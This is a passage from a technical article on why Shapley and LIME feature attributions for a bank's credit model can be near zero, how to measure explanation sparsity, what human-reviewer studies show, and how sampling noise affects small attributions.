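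To detect this, the analyst can calculate the share of the weight on references that differ from the case in the feature. With fixed weights, the attribution is this share times the average attribution against those references. At a bandwidth of 0.5, 1.8% of the weight is on renters and the average attribution against them is 10 points, which gives the 0.18 in the table. Reporting both numbers would help readers.

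The same effect appears in images. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a network's classification of handwritten 8s using 100 background images of 3s and 8s. The neighbourhood version concentrated the credit near the pen strokes, while the population-wide version was more diffuse. They expected this because the neighbours have similar strokes. A pixel that is black in the explained image and in all its close neighbours gets zero credit however the network uses it, so at least part of this sparsity comes from the similarity of the images.

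LIME can produce zeros in the same way when it replaces parts of an image with a fixed colour. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows this for a linear model. When the replacement is black (value 0), a region's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's weight times the pixel's value. In one example, the model had large weights in the lower right corner, but a region there got a coefficient of zero because all its pixels had value zero.

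Analysts can also use this effect deliberately. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation crediting only the features a rejected loan applicant can change may be more useful to the applicant. Choosing a reference of the same age, for example, gives age zero credit. This is reasonable for advising the applicant, but it doesn't show an auditor that the model ignores age.

### Everything shrinks together

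Suppose a linear model has independent standard normal features, and three of them have population-wide Shapley values of 3, 2 and 1. At a bandwidth of 0.5, each neighbourhood value is exactly one ninth of its population-wide value: 0.33, 0.22 and 0.11. At 0.2, each is one fifty-first. The shares remain 50%, 33% and 17% at both bandwidths, so the explanation is no sparser than before. But a chart that rounds to one decimal place will show the values at 0.2 as 0.1, 0.0 and 0.0.

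Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe the shrinkage at small bandwidths as regularisation. That term usually suggests that weak features drop out, but none do here. To put the methods on a common scale, the researchers divide the attributions either by the sum of their absolute values or by their standard deviation across features. Dividing by the sum is safer because the standard deviation can be zero, as it is in the running example, where the population-wide attributions are both 3.75.

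*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) reports that LIME's coefficients also vanish at small bandwidths, so it recommends large ones and considers the default satisfactory. It gives the default as √(0.75d) for d features, whereas LIME's documentation gives 0.75√d, which is about 13% smaller. A large bandwidth keeps the coefficients from vanishing but makes the explanation less local.

### What remains at small bandwidths

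For a smooth model, a short calculation shows how the attributions shrink and which are zero. Let f be the model and p the population density. Subscripts denote derivatives at the explained case, so f_j is the model's slope in feature j, f_jj is its curvature, and (log p)_j is the slope of the log density in feature j. Each reference has one fixed weight, as in the KernelSHAP version of the method.

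1. Write each reference as the case plus a shift u. The weights alone would make the shifts normally distributed around zero, with variance σ²/2 in every feature.
2. Where the density rises, there are more references on the higher side. The mean shift in feature j is therefore about (σ²/2)(log p)_j. The mean squared shift is about σ²/2, and the mean product of the shifts in two different features is small enough to ignore.
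3. Expand f to second order around the case. Only the absent features shift, so v(S) ≈ f(x) + (σ²/2) Σ [ f_j (log p)_j + f_jj/2 ], where the sum runs over the absent features.
4. Keeping feature j removes its term from the sum, whatever else S contains. The change in v is therefore the same in every order of arrival, and it equals the Shapley value:

φ(j) ≈ −(σ²/2) [ f_j (log p)_j + f_jj/2 ]

In the running example at (2, 2), the model is 2x₂², with a slope of 8 and a curvature of 4 in feature 2. For a standard normal feature, (log p)_j is minus the feature's value, here −2. The formula gives 7σ², or 0.28 at a bandwidth of 0.2, and the exact value is 0.27. The formula does not apply when the neighbourhood includes a jump, as happens near the switch. Inside a tree's cell, the slope and curvature are both zero, so the attributions are zero too.

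Every attribution contains the factor σ², so halving a small bandwidth divides each one by about four and barely changes the shares. The terms in brackets determine which features keep a share. The slope appears only multiplied by (log p)_j, so a feature with a steep slope can get zero attribution where the density is flat.

For the model 3x₁ + x₂² with independent standard normal features, feature 1 gets zero at the case (0, 1) because the density is level in x₁ there and the model has no curvature in x₁. By symmetry, this zero is exact at every bandwidth. Feature 2 gets about σ²/2 at small bandwidths, which is all the credit. Yet raising either feature alone by 1 would raise the output from 1 to 4, and at the case itself the model is steeper in x₁, with a slope of 3 compared with 2 in x₂.

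Moving the case to x₁ = 1 gives feature 1 an attribution of 0.33 at a bandwidth of 0.5, though its slope is the same. A neighbourhood Shapley value compares the case with the average of its neighbours. If equally many neighbours lie on either side, the effects of a straight slope cancel and the attribution is zero. In a skewed population, this happens at the most common value. In a population with two separate groups, it also happens at the point between them where cases are sparsest. A population-wide Shapley value could give the feature credit at either point.

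Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give a related formula for the bias of Smoothed SHAP in their supplement, but it includes only the curvature. The general formula for a Nadaraya–Watson average also includes the product of slope and density. If we applied the curvature-only formula to neighbourhood values, we would wrongly conclude that a linear model gives every feature zero at small bandwidths, which the 0.33 above contradicts.

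### Positive and negative contributions cancel

Feature 1's zero in the last example is an average of large values with opposite signs. Feature 1 gets +1.5 against a reference at x₁ = −0.5 and −1.5 against one at +0.5. At a bandwidth of 0.5, its mean absolute change is 0.80, compared with 0.50 for feature 2. Feature 1 therefore moves the output more among these neighbours than feature 2 does, even though feature 2 gets all the credit. This is easy to miss if the software stores only the averages.

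Contributions can also cancel within a single reference. Suppose a fraud filter outputs 1 when the billing and delivery countries differ and 0 when they match. In the explained order, both are the same foreign country, and in the reference order, both are domestic. Keeping only one foreign country creates a mismatch and raises the output to 1. Keeping the other as well returns it to 0. Each feature adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so both get zero, although changing either country alone would trigger the filter. The cancellation doesn't show in single-reference attributions, which are already averages over the sequences in which features are added, but it does show in the mean absolute change, which is 1 for both features.

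One published example of opposing contributions contains an error. Sundararajan and Najmi report attributions of 2.5 and −1.5 for min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with the case at (5, 1) and the reference at (0, 0). The output stays at 0 until both features have their actual values, so their own definition gives each feature 0.5, and the contributions don't cancel.

Changing the bandwidth can also produce a zero. For a fixed list of references, the weights change smoothly with the bandwidth, so an attribution that is positive at one bandwidth and negative at another must be zero somewhere between them. In the bicycle data, temperature has a positive attribution when compared against all days and a negative one when compared against similar days. An analyst who happened to choose the bandwidth where the sign changes would report that temperature did not matter.

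An explanation of the model 3x₁ + x₂² can mislead by giving both features zero, although the output depends on both. At (0, 0.8), feature 1 gets zero at every bandwidth. Feature 2 gets −0.36 against the whole population, +0.02 at a bandwidth of 0.5, and zero at a bandwidth of about 1.25, where the explanation is therefore empty.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* finds that LIME's coefficients can change sign with the bandwidth too, and calls this worrying because the affected features may be among the top-ranked ones. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) warns that LIME can accidentally give a coefficient of zero to a feature that is important to the prediction. Plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths reveals such a zero, because the curve crosses the axis instead of staying on it.

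### Weighting the absent features and conditioning on the present ones

Weighting by closeness in the absent features pulls every replacement value towards the case's own value. The composites then resemble the case, so v(S) stays near the prediction for every set S. A feature with a jump nearby can still change the output considerably, while the attributions of features with gentle effects shrink. This is why feature 1 gets 93% of the credit near the switch in the running example. The weighting tends to concentrate credit on fewer features, but it doesn't do so in the linear model with attributions of 3, 2 and 1.

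Conditioning on the kept features can have the opposite effect. Keeping one feature also changes which people supply the values of the others, so correlated features that the model ignores can get credit too, as in the earlier examples.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe an extreme case of credit spreading under conditioning. If each of the applicant's feature values is unique in the data, keeping any one of them leaves only the applicant. The first feature in every order then gets the whole prediction gap, so all features get equal credit, 5% each in a twenty-feature model, whatever the model does. Continuous measurements are often unique, and Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data makes all the attributions identical. They tried conditioning on similar values instead, within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, but the attributions varied with the tolerance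 and they found no clear way to choose it.

An explanation may thus have many features because of correlations in the data, or few because of similar references. If the two kinds of Shapley value disagree about how many features matter, that alone is not evidence about the model.

### A penalty or a cut-off removed the feature

Some methods produce zeros because their designers wanted short explanations. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, limits each explanation to at most K features. LIME chooses them with Lasso, a regression whose penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients forces some of them to zero, and then refits the chosen features by ordinary least squares. The analyst picks K, so K non-zero coefficients are not a finding that K features matter.

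The software behaves somewhat differently. According to the LIME documentation, explanations of tabular data contain at most ten features by default. If the limit is six or fewer, the program adds features one at a time (forward selection). If the limit is higher, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. Raising the limit from six to seven therefore changes the selection method, and the longer list may omit features that were on the shorter one. For images, the default limit is 100,000 regions, which is practically no limit, but the display function shows five and leaves out regions that count against the predicted label unless the user asks for them.

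LIME can also give almost no credit to features that duplicate each other's effect. In the example where the output is x₃ if x₁ or x₂ exceeds 1, both exceed it, so changing only one of them has no effect. LIME gives the most weight to inputs with few changed features, and in those at least one of the two usually still exceeds 1. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues attribute the near-zero values of x₁ and x₂ to this. Changing the two features together reveals their effect. An explanation can also omit something the model uses because it has no term for it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of image regions can explain.

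Users of KernelSHAP may not know that their software also limits the number of features in an explanation. According to the SHAP documentation, KernelExplainer's l1_reg option uses Lasso to select features before estimating their attributions. Since version 0.47.0, which SHAP's *Release notes* date to 5 March 2025, the default has been "num_features(10)", which selects the top ten features. The previous default, "auto", chose the number of features with the Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against complexity, but only when the program had evaluated less than 20% of the possible feature sets. Otherwise it applied no penalty.

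The change matters most for models with 11 to 13 features. With the default number of samples, the program covers at least a quarter of the possible sets for these models, so the old setting kept all their features, while the new one removes up to three. For the bank's model with twenty features, both settings select features, but the new one will leave at least ten attributions at zero whatever the model does. Someone comparing explanations from before and after the update could mistake the effect of the new default for a change in the model.

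Each explanation still sums to the difference between the prediction and the expected output, according to the SHAP documentation, so adding up the attributions does not reveal the missing features. The remaining features must receive the credit of those removed. Suppose twenty independent features each contribute exactly 1 to a prediction gap of 20. With the default setting, at most ten get any credit, so they average at least 2 each. The chart then shows ten features with twice their true effect and ten with none, and which ten get credit is arbitrary.

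An analyst can check whether the penalty caused the zeros by running the explanation again without it. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, a guide to a version of the method in the Alibi library, lists 0 and False as the l1_reg values that disable the penalty. Without the penalty to select features, the program must estimate more attributions from the same number of samples, so small attributions may be noisier and the analyst may need more samples.

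A chart that shows only the largest attributions is less harmful, because the complete list still exists. But the hidden features can together account for much of the total. If three bars show 2 each and seventeen hidden features have 0.4 each, the hidden features account for 6.8 of the total 12.8, or 53%. Some charts combine the hidden features in a final bar, but positive and negative values can cancel out in that bar, so the sum of their absolute values is more informative. Version 0.47.0 of SHAP added an option to leave the "sum of other features" out of its beeswarm plot, which shows the attributions of many cases at once.

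Software settings are the easiest cause to rule out, so it makes sense to check them before the references and the model outputs.

| Source of the near-zero attribution | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model is flat near the case | The references differ in the feature, but swapping its value hardly changes the output | Compute the mean absolute change; vary the feature within the neighbourhood and beyond it |
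| The references share the feature's value | Most of the weight is on references with the same value | Compute the attribution against only the references that differ, and report their share of the weight |
| All attributions shrink | The prediction gap falls too, while the shares hardly change | Compare shares of the total absolute attribution, without rounding first |
| Contributions cancel across references | Single-reference attributions have both signs, or the attribution changes sign with the bandwidth | Average the absolute single-reference attributions; plot a range of bandwidths |
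| Contributions cancel across sets | The feature raises the output in some sets and lowers it in others | Compute the mean absolute change over sets as well as references |
| Another feature has the same effect (LIME) | Changing either feature alone does nothing | Change both together |
| A penalty removed the feature | The number of non-zero attributions equals a setting, often ten | Run the explanation again with the penalty off |
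| The chart left the feature out | The visible bars do not add up to the prediction gap | Print all the attributions and the absolute sum of the hidden ones |

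## Measuring how sparse an explanation is

Suppose the bank's explanation consists of five attributions: 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The analyst needs an index to measure objectively how sparse this is, and different indices can rank the same explanations differently. The usual indices all start from the absolute values of the attributions, which sum to 10 here.

### The usual indices

The simplest index counts the attributions above a threshold. The count is 5 with a threshold of 0.4 and 3 with a threshold of 0.8. A fixed threshold works badly for neighbourhood Shapley values, because all the attributions can shrink together. If these five shrink to a ninth of their size, as in the earlier linear model, the count at 0.4 drops from 5 to 1, although each one's share of the total stays the same. A threshold of 10% of the total gives a count of 3 at either scale.

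Published counts are hard to compare. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports that SHAP explanations contain 20 to 25 of 92 features on one dataset, compared with 6 to 15 for a logic-based tool that looks for minimal explanations. The SHAP count includes every feature with a positive attribution, however small, and leaves out even large negative ones. Features that don't matter can also pass a threshold. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), an average of 47% of the features that passed had zero-weight connections to the network's hidden layer. The network cannot use such features, so their exact marginal Shapley values are zero, and estimation error is a likely reason they passed.

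The top-k share is the sum of the k largest absolute attributions divided by the sum of all absolute attributions. The top-2 share here is 8/10, or 80%. This is the easiest index to explain to a customer, but it doesn't show how the credit is divided within the top k or among the other features. The analyst should choose k before seeing the attributions, because a large enough k makes any explanation look sparse.

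The L1/L2 ratio is the sum of the absolute attributions divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. A lower ratio means a sparser explanation. Here it is 10/√35.5, or 1.68. Since n equal attributions give a ratio of √n, the squared ratio is an equivalent number of equal attributions, here 2.8. Effective sample size uses the same formula, with weights instead of attributions.

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines the complexity of an explanation as the entropy −Σ p(i) ln p(i), where p(i) is feature i's share of the total absolute attribution. Complexity is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and ln m when m features share it equally. The example has a complexity of 1.24, and the maximum for five features is 1.61. The exponential of the entropy, e^1.24 = 3.4, is easier to interpret because it is also an effective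 number of features. It is higher than the 2.8 from the squared ratio because small attributions affect entropy more than they affect a sum of squares.

The Gini index comes from research on inequality of wealth. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, it is

G = 1 − 2 Σ p(k) × (m − k + ½)/m

and the example scores 0.46. Equal attributions score 0. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, describe the index as running from 0 to 1, but its maximum for m features is 1 − 1/m. A two-feature explanation that gives one feature all the credit therefore scores only 0.5.

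### Which index suits an explanation

Working in signal processing, Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria. Sparsity should fall when part of a large coefficient is moved to a small one, and when every coefficient grows by the same amount. It should rise when one coefficient becomes very large, and when zeros are added to the list. It should stay the same when every coefficient is multiplied by a constant, and when the whole list is duplicated. Only the Gini index met all six criteria.

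According to Hurley and Rickard, the L1/L2 ratio (which they write inverted, as L2/L1) fails the tests of equal growth, duplication and extra zeros. They are wrong about equal growth. Adding 0.5 to each entry of (1, 3, 5), their own test case, raises L1/L2 from 1.52 to 1.57, so the list becomes less sparse, as it should. The same holds for any list of unequal magnitudes. The ratio therefore fails only the tests of duplication and extra zeros. The entropy that Bhatt and colleagues use, which differs from the entropies in Hurley and Rickard's comparison, also fails only those two tests.

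For an explanation, these two failures are arguably advantages. Duplicating the list gives the reader ten bars instead of five, which makes the explanation longer. Adding fifteen features that the model never uses leaves the non-zero bars unchanged but raises the Gini index from 0.46 to 0.87. A developer could therefore improve this score by adding useless columns to the data.

| Absolute attributions | At least 10% of the total | Top-2 share | L1/L2 | Gini | Effective number (entropy) |
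|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 80% | 1.68 | 0.46 | 3.4 |
| the same, plus fifteen zeros | 3 | 80% | 1.68 | 0.87 | 3.4 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 70% | 1.58 | 0.40 | 3.4 |
| 4, 4, 2, 0, 0 | 3 | 80% | 1.67 | 0.48 | 2.9 |
| 5 split into 2.5 and 2.5 | 4 | 55% | 2.09 | 0.33 | 4.9 |
| 3 and 1 combined into 4 | 2 | 90% | 1.55 | 0.43 | 2.8 |

The attributions (6, 1, 1, 1, 1) are sparser than the original example by the L1/L2 ratio, because squaring emphasises the one large attribution, but less sparse by the top-2 share and the Gini index. The effective number of features and the top-k share seem the most useful pair to report, since a reader can interpret both without knowing how many features the model has.

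Some measures use the model's behaviour instead of the attributions. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that entropy may not match how people think of complexity, and describes an alternative by Nguyen and Martínez, which is the smallest number of important features that must stay in place to keep the expected loss within a tolerance. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) also defines sparsity by the decision, and argues that one to three features can often explain a decision even if the model uses many more. These measures require further runs of the model, whereas every index in the table needs only the attributions.

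### Signs, averages and groups of features

Although the attributions sum to the prediction gap, dividing each one by the gap instead of the absolute total gives misleading percentages when contributions cancel. Suppose income gets 5, debt gets −4 and two minor features get 0.5 each, so the gap is 2. Income then accounts for 250% of the gap, debt for −200% and the two minor features together for 50%, although the minor features hold only 10% of the absolute attribution. The closer the gap is to zero, the more extreme the percentages become.

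Absolute shares avoid this problem, but they hide the cancellation between positive and negative attributions, so (5, −4, 0.5, 0.5) and (5, 4, 0.5, 0.5) have the same value on every index. Dividing the total absolute attribution by the size of the gap distinguishes them, giving 5 for the first list and 1 for the second.

Averaging several sparse explanations can produce one that is not sparse. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which both have the minimum complexity. Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum complexity for two features. A marginal Shapley value is an average of this kind, which is why the running example has an even split. An analyst who averages attributions over several runs or methods should therefore calculate the index from the averaged explanation that the customer will see.

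Every index also depends on how the data are divided into features. Suppose income has the attribution of 5, and the bank replaces the income column with two identical copies that the model weights equally. Each copy gets 2.5, and the effective number of features rises from 3.4 to 4.9 although the predictions stay the same. Correlated features that share a role in the model have a similar effect.

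Combining related features works in the other direction. If the attributions of 3 and 1 belong to two savings accounts, a single "savings" bar of 4 reduces the effective number to 2.8. Because the list is now shorter, the Gini index also falls, from 0.46 to 0.43, which would suggest a less sparse explanation. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) suggests explaining groups of correlated features instead of individual ones. The analyst can add up the attributions afterwards or treat the group as one player in the Shapley calculation, but the two methods generally give different results when features interact. Whichever method the bank uses, it needs to define the groups before comparing the sparsity of two explanations.

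### Reporting the prediction gap

An index based on shares doesn't measure what the attributions add up to. In the running example at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2, with a bandwidth of 0.5, feature 2 gets essentially all the credit. The effective number of features is 1.0, so the explanation is perfectly sparse, but the attributions add up to only 1.46 of the prediction's 8 points. The other 6.54 points are the neighbours' weighted mean prediction, which is the explanation's starting point. The population-wide explanation has an effective number of 2.0, and its attributions add up to 7.5 points.

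Near the switch, at x₁ = 0.1, the two quantities also change together. As the bandwidth goes from unlimited to 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the effective number falls from 2.0 to 1.9, 1.6 and 1.3, and the gap falls from 7.5 to 6.7, 5.3 and 3.1. A narrower bandwidth therefore concentrates the attributions on fewer features, but they explain a smaller gap. For this reason, the bank should report the prediction, the mean prediction over the references and the gap beside any index. If all the attributions are zero, the shares are undefined and there is no explanation whose sparsity can be measured.

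Ghalebikesabi and colleagues claim that neighbourhood Shapley values are sparser, but they report no sparsity index and rely mainly on how the explanations of handwritten digits look. The difference may well be real, but how sparse the images look depends partly on the colour scale, and a few digit images are weak evidence about tabular data such as loan applications. They could easily have computed the effective number of features for every test case and reported the gap beside it.

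### An audit with human reviewers

Researchers often use sparsity as a stand-in for how easily people can understand an explanation. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested this assumption with eight Shapley formulations, which differ in what replaces an absent feature. They applied them to two models on each of five datasets, covering credit, income, maternal health and card fraud. Then 37 people completed 3,735 case reviews, including some without an explanation for comparison.

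The researchers measured sparsity by the L1/L2 ratio and ranked the eight formulations for each combination of dataset and model, with rank 1 the sparsest. Filtered Conditional, which took references only from cases whose predictions fell within a chosen range, was the sparsest, with an average rank of 2.15. Conditional, which used proximity-weighted sampling to approximate the population given the values kept, was the least sparse, with an average rank of 5.68. This fits the earlier finding that conditioning can spread credit over correlated features. The audit did not include neighbourhood Shapley values, so the result isn't evidence against them. The ranks don't show how large the differences in sparsity were.

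In each review, the participant saw the model's score and the case's data, usually with a bar chart of attributions and short sentences derived from it. The participant judged whether the case was a risk, stated their confidence and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. Filtered Conditional had an odds ratio of 0.68 for clarity relative to the average. If participants rated half of all explanations clear, they would rate about 40% of Filtered Conditional's clear. Joint-Marginal, which draws each absent value independently from the population, was rated clearest but ranked fifth for sparsity. Its odds ratio was 1.52, or about 60% rated clear under the same assumption.

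Reviewers were also less confident in individual cases when explanations were sparser, after the researchers controlled for case difficulty and reviewer experience. Conditional explanations, the least sparse, raised confidence the most compared with no explanation. No formulation detectably improved accuracy, so lower confidence is not necessarily a disadvantage. Extra confidence may lead reviewers to trust the model too readily, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call a risk of automation bias.

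The odds ratios for accuracy ranged from 0.76 to 1.19. The standard error for Joint-Marginal implies a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the study cannot rule out a useful improvement from that formulation.

A more serious limitation for the question of length is that every chart showed the four features with the largest attributions, so reviewers never compared a short chart with a long one. A sparser explanation changed which features appeared and how unequal their bars were, but it didn't give the reviewer less to read. The audit is good evidence that a low L1/L2 ratio doesn't guarantee clarity, but it is almost no evidence about whether people do better with shorter lists.

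Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, but the finding that explanations did not improve decisions is unlikely to help sell explanation software. The fraud dataset is proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat that part of the study in full, although the researchers have released the review data.

### Studies in which the length varied

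*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) gives more direct evidence in favour of brevity. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. The predictions were identical in all versions, and everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at working out what the model would predict.

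However, they did not follow the model more closely when that would have helped them. In three of the experiments, people who could see the coefficients were also worse at correcting large errors for unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual features, which suggests that the extra information had distracted people. A later, unplanned analysis found that people did worst when they saw all eight coefficients.

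This supports showing fewer numbers, but the two-feature version completely described its model. A chart with the top two of twenty attributions leaves out features that affect the prediction, so people may not be able to predict the model's output from it. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also argues that the result may not apply to more complex models, because predicting a linear model's output takes only simple multiplication.

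Other experiments used written rules. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) invented rules about aliens' food and medicine preferences, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. They varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and the repetition of terms. New concepts affected performance more than repetition did. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), by largely the same group, found that people took longer with more complex explanations and were less satisfied with them, but that complexity had little effect on accuracy.

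The effort of learning new concepts matters when features are grouped. If the bank combines several columns into one bar called "affordability", every count-based index improves, but the applicant has to learn what "affordability" includes. Two familiar bars might be quicker to understand than one unfamiliar bar.

There is also evidence against making explanations as short as possible. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) describes studies of explanations that tell people what would have changed the outcome. Participants rated those with two or three changed features much better than those with one. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, in which complete explanations were important for building an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked. They also cite a 2015 study of clinical decision software by Bussone and colleagues, in which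 detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while giving short explanations or none prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. Confidence followed a similar pattern in the 2026 audit.

Feature attributions may not help people make decisions, however long or short the list is. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran a large experiment with placebo explanations as a control, and found that feature attributions helped only marginally and sometimes led to worse decisions. The bank can therefore most easily justify a short list as a way to save the applicant time. It would have to test with applicants whether the list also helps them understand a refusal, and with loan officers whether it helps them spot a mistake.

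## Separating small attributions from sampling noise

Sparsity indices are calculated as if the attributions were exact, but most software estimates them from random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* gives an example from the German credit data, in which two runs on the same model and the same refusal produced different top three features. One run listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and the other listed savings, checking account status and credit history. A bank that ran the software once would have sent the applicant one of these lists without knowing about the other. Random sampling can also produce a near-zero attribution by chance.

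### Two sources of noise

One source of noise is the choice of feature sets. A model with twenty features has over a million possible sets, so KernelSHAP evaluates only some of them. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) describes this choice by grouping the sets into layers. Layer 1 contains the sets with one feature present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 sets, KernelSHAP evaluates all 30 sets in layer 1 and all 210 in layer 2, then draws the other 960 at random from the five remaining layers, so the selection differs from run to run.

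The other source of noise is the choice of references. The value function averages over a whole population or neighbourhood, but the estimate averages over perhaps 100 people. This noise remains even if the program evaluates every feature set. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* cites a study in which explanations became more stable as the number of references rose from 100 to 1,000.

Adding up the attributions doesn't reveal noise from the sampled feature sets or references, because each run's attributions sum to that run's own estimate of the prediction gap. An analyst can measure the noise from the feature sets by rerunning the program with new sets and the same references, then measure the noise from the references by keeping the sets fixed and changing the references.

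### How a narrow neighbourhood adds noise

Weighting the references by closeness increases the second kind of noise because fewer references contribute to the average. In the running example, an analyst might have only five references at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2, just on the positive side of the switch.

| Reference | Squared distance | Feature 1 against it alone | Feature 2 against it alone | Weight, bandwidth 1 | Weight, bandwidth 0.5 | Weight, bandwidth 0.2 |
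|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.3, 1.8) | 0.08 | 0 | 1.52 | 0.923 | 0.726 | 0.135 |
| B (−0.2, 1.6) | 0.25 | 9.84 | 0.72 | 0.779 | 0.368 | 0.002 |
| C (0.6, 1.5) | 0.50 | 0 | 3.50 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.000 |
| D (−0.5, 1.2) | 1.00 | 8.16 | 1.28 | 0.368 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| E (1.1, 1.0) | 2.00 | 0 | 6.00 | 0.135 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At a bandwidth of 1, the weights add up to 2.81 and their squares to 1.98, so the effective sample size is 2.81²/1.98 = 4.0. It falls to 2.3 at a bandwidth of 0.5 and to 1.03 at 0.2, where reference A has nearly all the weight.

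The estimated attributions for the two features are 3.79 and 1.91 at a bandwidth of 1, 3.02 and 1.50 at 0.5, and 0.14 and 1.51 at 0.2. As the bandwidth approaches zero, the estimates approach 0 and 1.52, the attributions against A alone. The theoretical limit is zero for both features. If A were missing from the sample, the estimates would approach 9.84 and 0.72, the attributions against B.

At a bandwidth of 0.2, the exact values are 2.85 for feature 1 and 0.22 for feature 2. The five references therefore produce an explanation that is about as sparse as the correct one but credits the wrong feature. Feature 1's estimate is small because the nearest reference happens to be on the same side of the switch, not because of anything in the model.

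### Estimating the standard error

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give a variance estimator in their supplement. For each set S, it starts with the variance of the weighted mean output:

s²(S) = Σ wᵢ² (fᵢ − v(S))² / (Σ wᵢ)²

Here wᵢ is the weight of reference i and fᵢ is the model's output for the composite made from it. To get the variance of feature j's attribution, they add s²(S) and s²(S ∪ {j}) for every set S without j, multiply by the square of the Shapley weight, and sum over the sets. (With equal weights, s² is the ordinary variance divided by the number of references. The supplement's wording would have the analyst divide by that number again, which is a mistake.)

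The calculation treats the terms as independent, but they are not, because every set takes its replacement values from the same references. The resulting error can be large. Suppose a model adds up 19 of 20 independent standard normal features and ignores the last, and the attributions are computed with 100 equally weighted references. The formula gives every feature a standard error of about 0.03, but the correct value is 0.10 for each of the 19 features and exactly zero for the ignored one.

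If each reference has one fixed weight, the neighbourhood value is a weighted mean of the single-reference attributions, so the analyst can put those attributions into the formula for s² in place of the outputs. This accounts for the shared references but not for noise from sampling the feature sets. For feature 1 in the running example, again at x₁ = 0.1 but with 1,000 references, the formula gives approximately the following.

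| Bandwidth | Exact attribution | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 3.75 | 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 4.16 | 191 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 4.31 | 39 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 2.85 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

At a bandwidth of 0.2, a typical 95% interval would run from about −0.9 to 6.6, which includes zero even though feature 1 has 93% of the credit. The interval is also unreliable with so few effective references, because it assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed.

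Ghalebikesabi and colleagues report a similar increase for the bicycle data. For the hour of the day, they give a standard error of about 128 for the population-wide value and one that falls from about 582 to 131 for the neighbourhood value, apparently as the bandwidth widens. These figures are probably not standard errors in the usual sense; they look more like standard deviations that were not divided by the square root of the sample size. With the 2,000 references they used, a standard error of 128 would mean that the attributions against individual references have a standard deviation of about 5,700 rentals an hour, whereas the supplement's box plots for a smaller model span only about 600.

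The ratio is still informative if both figures come from the same calculation. Offsetting noise that is 4.5 times as large takes about 21 times as many references. That would be over 41,000 references, but the dataset has only about 17,400 hours.

### Intervals that measure something else

Several methods produce intervals for Shapley values, but the intervals are not interchangeable. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) estimates the uncertainty in KernelSHAP's output and uses it to decide when the program has drawn enough samples. An interval based on this estimate can become very narrow even if the references are a poor sample of the neighbourhood.

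Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct confidence intervals for a feature's mean absolute and mean squared attribution over a population. These intervals include uncertainty about the fitted model because they concern the true relationship between the features and the outcome. They are unsuitable for the bank, which is explaining the score that its fitted model gave one applicant. For a single case, Whitehouse and colleagues cite a kernel-smoothing method by Miftachov and colleagues, but it also concerns the true relationship and requires that relationship to be smooth.

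*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness to small changes in the data by calculating how far the attributions could move if a few unlabelled cases were added to the leaves of a decision tree or random forest. *RoSHAP* (2026) studies the whole distribution of attributions across samples and resamples. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) resamples the data with the bootstrap to obtain confidence sets for Shapley values that describe why a treatment works better for some people than for others. An analyst who reports an interval should therefore state which of the feature sets, references, training data or model varied to produce it.

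### Calling an attribution negligible

An interval that includes zero does not show that the attribution is zero. A small or badly weighted sample gives wide intervals, which easily include zero. If analysts treated such attributions as zero, they could make any explanation sparser by using fewer references.

Equivalence testing, a standard method in drug trials, reverses the burden of proof. For the bank, it could work like this:

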